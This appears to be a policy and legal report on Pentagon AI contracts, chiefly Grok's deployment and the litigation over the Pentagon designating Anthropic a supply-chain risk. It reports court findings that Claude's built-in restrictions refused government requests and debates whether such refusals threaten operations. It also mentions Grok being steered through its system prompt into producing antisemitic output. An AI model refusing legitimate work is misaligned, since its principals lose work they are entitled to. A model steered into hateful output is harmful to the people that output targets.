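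Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first head of the Pentagon's joint AI center, called this a missed opportunity to explain how the department would test the models. He also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their models' weights, which would let the government do much more of its own testing. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it doesn't share its weights, and xAI didn't respond.

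Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told DefenseScoop that proper testing usually takes much longer than the Pentagon had spent on the awards. She cited Grok's praise of Hitler that month, when it also called itself "MechaHitler". She said xAI had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, to push it toward a particular view. In her view, this showed that a company, or an enemy who got access, could steer a model the military relied on.

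The Pentagon's reply was vague but defensible. The awards paid for prototypes, and building a prototype is one way to learn whether a model is good enough. The Hitler posts also came from the consumer version of Grok, and a change to its instructions wouldn't automatically reach a separate copy on a military network. The posts are therefore better evidence about xAI's quality control than about how the military version behaves. But testing during the prototype stage is a sound approach only if the Pentagon finished testing before it used Grok in a war, and it has published no results.

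### The letters about Grok

Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth about the award in September 2025. *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), a press release from her office, cites a former Pentagon contracting official who said that xAI's contract "came out of nowhere" after other companies had been under consideration for months. *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (2025), an article her office excerpted, reports that the Pentagon hadn't considered xAI for such a contract before March 2025, when Musk was working for the Trump administration.

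Warren asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk during that time and who would be accountable if Grok failed. She asked for answers by September 24, and none appears to be public. A late addition suggests the Pentagon had less time to examine xAI, but it doesn't show that Musk influenced the award.

Six Democratic senators wrote next, on February 9, 2026, two weeks before news of the classified deal. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026), they asked whether the Pentagon had reviewed Grok's antisemitic and sexual output or compared Grok with other models. They also asked whether outside companies could see the military's prompts, Grok's answers and the logs. SpaceX, itself a defense contractor, had just bought xAI.

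Oversight by the developer looks less attractive because, if xAI can see enough of the logs to catch misuse, SpaceX might also learn about the Pentagon's plans for programs it wants to bid on. A contract could let a few cleared xAI employees read the logs and forbid them to share anything with SpaceX's sales staff, but nobody outside the deal knows whether this one does.

The letters became more specific after xAI signed. In March, Warren cited a Wall Street Journal report that the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI had circulated memos warning about Grok's safety and left partly because safety had become "an afterthought". She asked what the department had done about those warnings and what would keep Grok from contributing to mistaken targeting.

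By July, Warren was asking about current practice as well as the contracts. She asked whether the Pentagon used AI to analyze bulk data on Americans or to choose targets, and how it checked the accuracy of the models' output. Again, no answer appears to be public, although the department could have briefed members in private.

The Pentagon was more forthcoming when it had something to gain. Three weeks before Warren's July letter, it volunteered the sworn statement Fields reported, about Grok and the Iran strikes, to help protect xAI's data center.

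In October, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Trump about reports that he had spent hours using Grok in December 2025 and asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of Nicolás Maduro. They told him that the law requires the White House to preserve prompts and answers used for official business. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* that the senior Democrats on two House committees had requested a closed briefing on record-keeping, contracts with AI suppliers and cybersecurity.

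The October letter to Trump also says that US forces were preparing to intercept a Chinese ship because an intelligence report claimed it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Officials discovered in time that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The letter doesn't identify the chatbot. A legal review might well have missed the mistake, because a lawyer asked to approve the interception would have started from the same false report.

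### Why few cases reach a court

A court can order the government to stop only if someone brings a case. To sue in federal court, a person needs "standing", meaning a real injury that the court could remedy. The protesters whose phones the agency tracked wouldn't know they were on a list. In 2013, the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to Section 702 surveillance in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* because the lawyers, journalists and rights groups who sued couldn't show that the government was about to intercept their messages.

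If a leak solved that problem and a protester sued, the government could claim the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. Sometimes the case can't continue without that evidence. The Supreme Court set out the privilege in 1953, when it let the Air Force withhold an accident report from the widows of three civilians who had died in a bomber crash. The report became public decades later. It described maintenance failures and contained little that appeared to be secret.

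Courts are even more reluctant to review attacks abroad. In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., dismissed a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that the United States had bombed in 1998. The owners denied any link to terrorism, but the court held that judges couldn't second-guess the decision to strike. A family in Iran who believed that Grok had helped select their house as a target would face the same obstacle.

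Criminal defendants have a better chance, because they could ask the judge to exclude evidence from the phone records, as the defendants did in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*. But that would work only if prosecutors disclosed where the evidence came from, and an agency that only wanted to know who its critics were would never bring a prosecution.

### Records requests and the press

The Intercept got the prototype contracts through the Freedom of Information Act, which doesn't require people to show an injury. The act is better suited to finding out what the Pentagon bought than how the Pentagon used it. It exempts properly classified information, companies' confidential business information and much internal legal advice. For Grok, those exemptions could cover the prompts, the price and the lawyers' opinions.

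Toh and Ayoub note that public spending databases omit classified contracts and offer little detail about the rest. Between 2024 and 2025, the Pentagon also removed some contracts for drone surveillance and intelligence sharing from public view.

Journalists can get around these limits when officials talk to them. The press first reported the Grok agreement and also reported the NSA's concerns about Grok. But reporters depend on what sources choose to reveal and can't compel anyone to produce the contract. In October 2025, most major news organizations gave up their Pentagon passes rather than accept new rules on seeking information that officials hadn't authorized for release. The Pentagon called the rules common sense and said they protected national security.

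### Bills that would set limits

Congress could avoid some of these problems by writing limits into law before a doubtful use occurs. Its main chance to do so is the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would require human judgment over lethal force, as the previous section described. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States.

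If the final law were that simple, it would make the list of protesters illegal no matter who had bought the data. It would also go further than Anthropic's exclusion by protecting a single person as well as a crowd. But the Arms Control Association found the draft's surveillance protections less specific than those in rival Democratic bills, so a great deal could depend on how any exceptions are worded.

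The Senate draft would also create a record of AI failures and near misses, and the House bill has a similar reporting program, according to MeriTalk. The House bill could also address a weakness in the Pentagon's weapons policy. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the House committee's version would extend the limits on autonomous weapons to AI that plans missions or selects targets. Grok's reported work in Maven is much closer to that than to firing a weapon. The House Armed Services Committee evidently wants the Pentagon to move faster too, since a text from the committee pairs the policy update with a framework for rapidly deploying new AI models.

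Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require an under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or someone more senior to approve "high-consequence" uses in writing. These include recommending targets for lethal operations and some analysis of people inside the United States. Before approving a use, the official would need realistic tests, a legal review and logs that investigators could examine later.

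The Pentagon would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first deployment in each category of use, or within 48 hours afterward in extraordinary circumstances. If this had been law in 2025, Congress would probably have known about Grok's role in targeting before or soon after it began. But the notices would cover categories of use, not individual operations, so they wouldn't reveal a particular misuse.

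Two other Senate bills deal with weapons. Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would set requirements for human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons, and Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would add design and safety rules that also cover semi-autonomous weapons. Gillibrand, Kelly and Schiff all introduced their bills in June, and the Senate referred them to the Armed Services Committee. The Arms Control Association reported that the committee took its text mostly from a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons and also used substantial parts of Kelly's.

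The defense bill has met opposition for reasons unrelated to AI. On July 14, a motion to begin debate in the Senate won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Democrats objected to the war with Iran and the size of the budget. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists another motion to take up the bill on July 27. The House passed its version on July 22. Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026) gives the vote as 216 to 212, while MeriTalk gives it as 219 to 206. House leaders planned to attach a disputed voting bill, which had already stalled in the Senate, before sending the defense bill there.

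In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed a version. Negotiators were still working on a compromise in November, and they could drop or rewrite any of the AI provisions. The Senate draft would also rely on the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, whose staff Hegseth halved, to make sure that autonomous systems work in realistic conditions.

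## What are the arguments over developer limits, and how have courts treated them?

Courts have disagreed about what the government may do to an AI developer that insists on limiting how the military uses its model. In August 2026 a federal judge in California threw out one of the Pentagon's two supply-chain risk designations of Anthropic, along with some much broader bans. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work. The courts haven't decided whether developers should be able to set such limits.

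The Pentagon has a strong case against letting a supplier intervene in operations, but a weaker one against letting a supplier refuse to sell its product for particular uses. Anthropic has good reasons to withhold its own product, but they don't show that a company should decide what the law should be.

### Who should decide military policy?

When Trump banned Anthropic's technology on February 27, he wrote that the commander in chief and the leaders he appoints decide how the military fights. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth added that "unelected tech executives" do not decide this. Voters who dislike a president's wars can replace the president, but they have no such power over Anthropic's chief executive.

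Amodei agrees with much of this. In his public refusal he wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". But a company that declines to supply a tool isn't deciding policy. If a print shop refuses to print recruiting posters, the Army can hire another one without changing its recruiting policy.

The Pentagon could answer that there are many printers and only a few leading AI developers. In early February Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, so a limit on Claude in practice limited the military. If every leading developer had refused the same use, they could have blocked it without a vote. That worry is reasonable, but it is mostly a reason to have several suppliers, and by May the Pentagon had eight companies on its list for classified networks.

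The argument that elected officials should set the limits also supports the Pentagon less clearly than Hegseth suggested. He created the "any lawful use" rule in a memorandum, and Congress never voted on it. Under that argument, Congress could impose the same limits that Anthropic wanted.

### Could a supplier's limits disrupt an operation?

Suppose a Navy team builds a ship's missile defense tool around Claude. Shortly before the ship sails, someone asks whether the tool is a fully autonomous weapon under Anthropic's terms. If the contract doesn't clearly define that term, the Navy must ask Anthropic, redesign the tool or risk breaking the contract.

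The Washington appeals court took this kind of problem seriously. The majority warned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues more carefully that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, compared with 15 supporting Anthropic.

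The fear of a sudden shutdown is a weak objection to Anthropic's contract, because the company can't access a model that the Pentagon has already installed. Anthropic's model may still refuse a request because of its training, but so may Grok. The sensible precaution is to test any model before depending on it.

Thayer's point about uncertainty still stands despite this answer. An officer might drop a lawful plan because nobody is sure whether Anthropic's terms allow it. Such cases should be rare if the Pentagon meant what its spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said in February, that it "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). But the Pentagon and Anthropic could sincerely disagree about what counts as mass surveillance. A contract with clear definitions and a fast way to settle disputes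 could reduce the problem, so the uncertainty is a better argument against vague limits than against all limits.

### Do other suppliers accept lawful use without limits?

Hegseth told Amodei on February 24 that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. The way weapons sales work seems to support his point, since a company that sells bombs to the Air Force doesn't get to choose the targets.

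Hegseth exaggerated, at least about the concerns. Three days later, OpenAI signed a contract with clauses on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Google's reported deal also mentions both. He was more accurate about vetoes, since most of OpenAI's published clauses forbid only what the law or Pentagon policy already forbids, and Google reportedly gave up any right to block lawful operations.

Even if every other supplier had accepted the standard without objection, that wouldn't show that the Pentagon should want it. The comparison with weapons makers is more useful. The maker of a jet engine tells the Air Force how hot the engine can safely run, but a pilot may decide to exceed that temperature in an emergency. By this analogy, Anthropic should warn the Pentagon that Claude is unreliable in autonomous weapons and then leave the decision to the military. The analogy works less well for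 surveillance, because Anthropic's main fear there is that Claude would be effective.

### May a company turn down military work?

Even Thayer accepts that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". The California court likewise treated the Pentagon's freedom to choose another vendor as undisputed. The Pentagon's complaint is that Anthropic, rather than declining, wanted to keep selling, with conditions, to a customer that had come to depend on it. On this view, a supplier is free to refuse work but can't fairly impose new rules once the customer relies on its product.

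But Anthropic has a much better argument on fairness to the customer. Its two exclusions had been in the military's terms from the start, and the Pentagon wanted to change them. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help replace Claude.

No court has decided whether the Defense Production Act could force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use it. The threat also undercut the Pentagon's position. Lin pointed out that using the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger.

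### How much should the maker's knowledge count?

Since Anthropic has never tested Claude in either of the excluded uses, its opinion on autonomous weapons is informed but not conclusive.

One reason to take the warning seriously is that sellers usually exaggerate what their products can do, while Anthropic risked losing a large customer by saying its product wasn't ready. The refusal also brought publicity. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store during the dispute, and Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for public relations. But the company faced a possible loss of billions of dollars when it refused, so the refusal seems unlikely to have been a publicity stunt.

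A warning might be less effective than a ban when a commander is in a hurry. The people most likely to suffer from a mistake, such as civilians near a target, aren't parties to the contract and can't insist on more testing. These are good reasons for someone to have the power to forbid an unreliable use, but they don't establish that the company should have it. The company has never claimed to represent those civilians, and it might relax its limits when its finances or managers change.

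### What if the law is out of date?

The unsettled law on purchased phone records gives some support to Anthropic's argument that surveillance law hasn't kept up with AI. The natural objection is that Congress should fix outdated laws. If every supplier imposed its own view of what the law should be, the Pentagon would have one surveillance policy for Claude, another for Grok and a third for ChatGPT. A future developer might also set limits that Anthropic's supporters would hate, such as forbidding the military to use its model to investigate extremist groups the developer liked.

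Anthropic can reply that its limit binds only the use of Claude. The Pentagon can buy another model if the company is wrong, losing some time and money. But if the Pentagon is wrong about mass surveillance, millions of people could lose their privacy before Congress reacts. This is a reasonable argument for a temporary limit by one company, but it gets weaker as more companies adopt the same limit, because the Pentagon then has fewer alternatives.

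### The case for leaving it to Congress

Another view is that legislation should set the limits, rather than a company's policy or the Pentagon's discretion. A company can drop its policy without asking the public, and the defense secretary can rewrite department rules or let officials waive them, while legislators would have to defend a statute to voters. Anthropic cannot credibly dismiss this view, since it has long supported more regulation of AI.

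The Pentagon can accept it too, because "all lawful use" adjusts automatically when the law changes. This is the best thing about the standard.

Legislation would be better than either alternative, but Congress may not act, and a statute would be hard to enforce on a classified network. Until Congress passes one, someone has to decide what happens. A supplier that withholds its own product usurps Congress's role less than one that tries to control what the Pentagon does with other products, and Anthropic was only withholding its own.

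### Does xAI's acceptance weaken Anthropic's refusal?

xAI's reported acceptance weakened Anthropic's bargaining position. Once the Pentagon had another supplier, it could afford to lose Claude, and Hegseth could present Anthropic as the only company causing trouble.

xAI's agreement did much less to answer Anthropic's reasons for wanting limits. Accepting "all lawful use" doesn't amount to claiming that Grok is reliable enough to control weapons, and xAI has not published test results or other evidence that it is. Grok might be better or worse than Claude at this. The agreement also doesn't show whether the law on surveillance has kept up.

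A refusal is less effective when a rival accepts the terms, since the Pentagon may do with Grok what it can't do with Claude. It can still cause delay, as the military needed more than six months to move most of its classified work off Claude. A company may also reasonably refuse to take part in something it can't prevent.

xAI's acceptance helped Anthropic in one respect. Once the Pentagon had a supplier willing to do what Anthropic wouldn't, it could hardly say that Anthropic had a veto over military policy. Buying Grok was also an obvious alternative to calling Anthropic a security risk.

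### What refusal cost Anthropic

The government went far beyond canceling Anthropic's contract. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, including those with no role in defense. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would bar a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer emails from civilian customers.

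The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the State Department told staff in an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". The National Nuclear Security Administration sent the company stop-work orders. One Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures, according to the California court.

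Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures, if left in force, would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". An injunction stopped many of the measures on March 26. Reuters reports the company as saying that the designation has already cost it billions, but the figure in the court record is a forecast, and the actual loss is unclear. The government pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave them little weight because the injunction was protecting the company by then.

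The label also hurt Anthropic's reputation. The government more typically gives it to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk twice, under two laws with similar wording, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. This explains much of the confusion about the lawsuits.

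| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A law Congress passed after raising concerns in 2010 about attacks on Pentagon systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
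| What the Pentagon may exclude | A supplier of technology for national security systems | A supplier of information technology to the department or its contractors for their work with it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, which has exclusive review |
| Result | Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026 | The court ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon on September 25, 2026 |

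Neither law allowed the ban Hegseth announced on February 27. Under the 2018 law, for example, the Pentagon can forbid a company that makes trucks for the Army and delivery vans for shops from using Claude in its Army work, but the company can still use Claude to design the vans.

### Why the California judge ruled for Anthropic

Lin reviewed Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252, and called the government's measures "illegal and baseless". Her main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The First Amendment lets the government choose its suppliers but generally forbids it from retaliating against a company for criticizing officials.

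The officials' own words were strong evidence of retaliation. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael complained in his memo justifying the designation that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. Lin rejected this argument because the Pentagon had accepted the two exclusions for two years without calling them a security risk, and Michael was still trying to make a deal the day after Hegseth signed the designation.

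Lin also held that Anthropic didn't fit the law's definition. In her view, Congress was worried about hidden acts by adversaries, such as planting malicious code, and not open arguments about a contract. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models, so its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

The Pentagon also skipped required steps. The law required Hegseth to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they wouldn't work, but his letters didn't. The Pentagon's regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Instead, Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic, and dated it one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the result. The Pentagon gave Anthropic no chance to answer the accusations first, and Lin found no emergency that justified skipping this step.

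For the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, the government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for agencies that hadn't acted on the order or had taken only provisional steps. She decided that Anthropic should get a permanent injunction, but made clear that it wouldn't stop agencies from lawfully ending their contracts, and the Pentagon had always been free to stop buying Claude.

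### Why the Washington court ruled for the Pentagon

The Washington case concerned the exclusion under section 4713, not Trump's government-wide order or Hegseth's ban on contractors. Judge Gregory Katsas, in a majority opinion joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that using Claude was a national security risk.

Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon couldn't be sure Claude would perform as it needed. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent certain tasks, and those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad.

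On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. In their April order, which The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted, the same three judges had called the refusal the "impetus" for the designation.

The majority also found the procedure fair. The 2018 law normally requires notice before an exclusion, but it lets the Pentagon delay notice for an urgent national security need. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had told Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to object afterward. Anthropic had complained that it didn't receive the formal determination, dated March 3, until March 19, although it received a letter about the designation on March 4.

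Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, probably arguing that Anthropic did not fall within the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary says she argued that it "did fall" within the definition, but that would have been a reason to join the majority, so the summary has probably left out "not". If so, she agreed with Lin, who was interpreting a different law, that Anthropic's conduct wasn't the kind of threat Congress had in mind.

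### How far do the rulings conflict?

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the statutes. Section 4713 didn't require the Pentagon to show that Anthropic was an "adversary", and it uses the word "manipulate", which can be broader than the other statute's "subvert". Both differences helped the government in the Washington case.

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words point to different threats. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things like those before it, which here would mean hostile tampering. The Pentagon can fairly answer that Congress chose "any person" and could have written "adversary" again.

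Katsas's reading is awkward because it could make Grok a supply-chain risk too. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and on this reading, openly adding refusals can count as such a risk. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case, makes a similar complaint. The Pentagon might never use the law this way against a company it likes, but a law that covers every supplier gives it a lot of discretion over which ones to punish.

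The judges also drew different conclusions from the same incidents. The best-known refusal of a government request involved the health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Lin considered it a misunderstanding that Anthropic had helped to fix, but Katsas counted such refusals as evidence that Claude might be unreliable for the military. Lin saw little significance in an Anthropic executive's question about the foreign operation, while Katsas thought the episode had given the Pentagon good reason to be uncertain.

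Lin and Katsas disagreed because they focused on different risks. Lin considered whether Anthropic might secretly sabotage its model, and there was hardly any evidence of that. Katsas also worried that Claude might openly refuse to do something, which is much more likely but easier to discover in testing and plan around.

The First Amendment rulings are the hardest to reconcile. Lin's view is more convincing for the government-wide ban and the attempted boycott, since a dispute over two military uses doesn't explain why a housing agency had to stop using Claude. The majority's view is more plausible for the narrower exclusion because the Pentagon did care about the contract term, having demanded "all lawful uses" for months before the dispute became public. The Pentagon could still have acted partly to punish Anthropic for speaking out.

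### Where the cases stand

The August ruling left the designation under section 4713 in force, though Thayer's statement the next day described the court as setting aside "the Department of War's designation", as if there were only one. The section 4713 designation still stood because the Washington court had refused to suspend it in April. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes its judges as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in how the military gets AI during a war.

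On October 13 Anthropic asked the three judges or the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and with Lin's decision. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company warns that other American businesses could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

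The petition was still pending on November 20. Appeals courts rarely rehear cases as a full court, but Morse thinks this one probably will, because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample, and Morse may have picked cases that fit the prediction. If the court denies the petition, Anthropic could ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

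In California, the government appealed Lin's temporary injunction on April 2. Both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. No appeal of her August decision appears to be public. The government normally has 60 days to appeal a final judgment, but Lin planned a separate order on the remedy, so it's unclear when that period began. The Washington ruling doesn't bind the Ninth Circuit, although the judges there could find it persuasive.

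### How much of Claude is left in the Pentagon?

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The deadline therefore fell in early September, and the Pentagon appears to have missed it. By Michael's account, about a tenth of its classified work still ran on Anthropic's models on September 10, and no public source confirms that this work has moved since.

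In April, news reports cited by the California court said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that is useful for cybersecurity. If the reports were right, the agency was adopting an Anthropic model while other parts of the department were under orders to remove them. Lin thought the government's interest in Mythos was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

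Contractors may go further than the law requires. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. For the company that makes Army trucks and delivery vans, dropping Claude altogether might be easier than proving that nobody used it on the trucks.

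If Anthropic wins a rehearing, the court could lift the exclusion and let contractors use Claude in Pentagon work again, but the Pentagon still wouldn't have to buy it.
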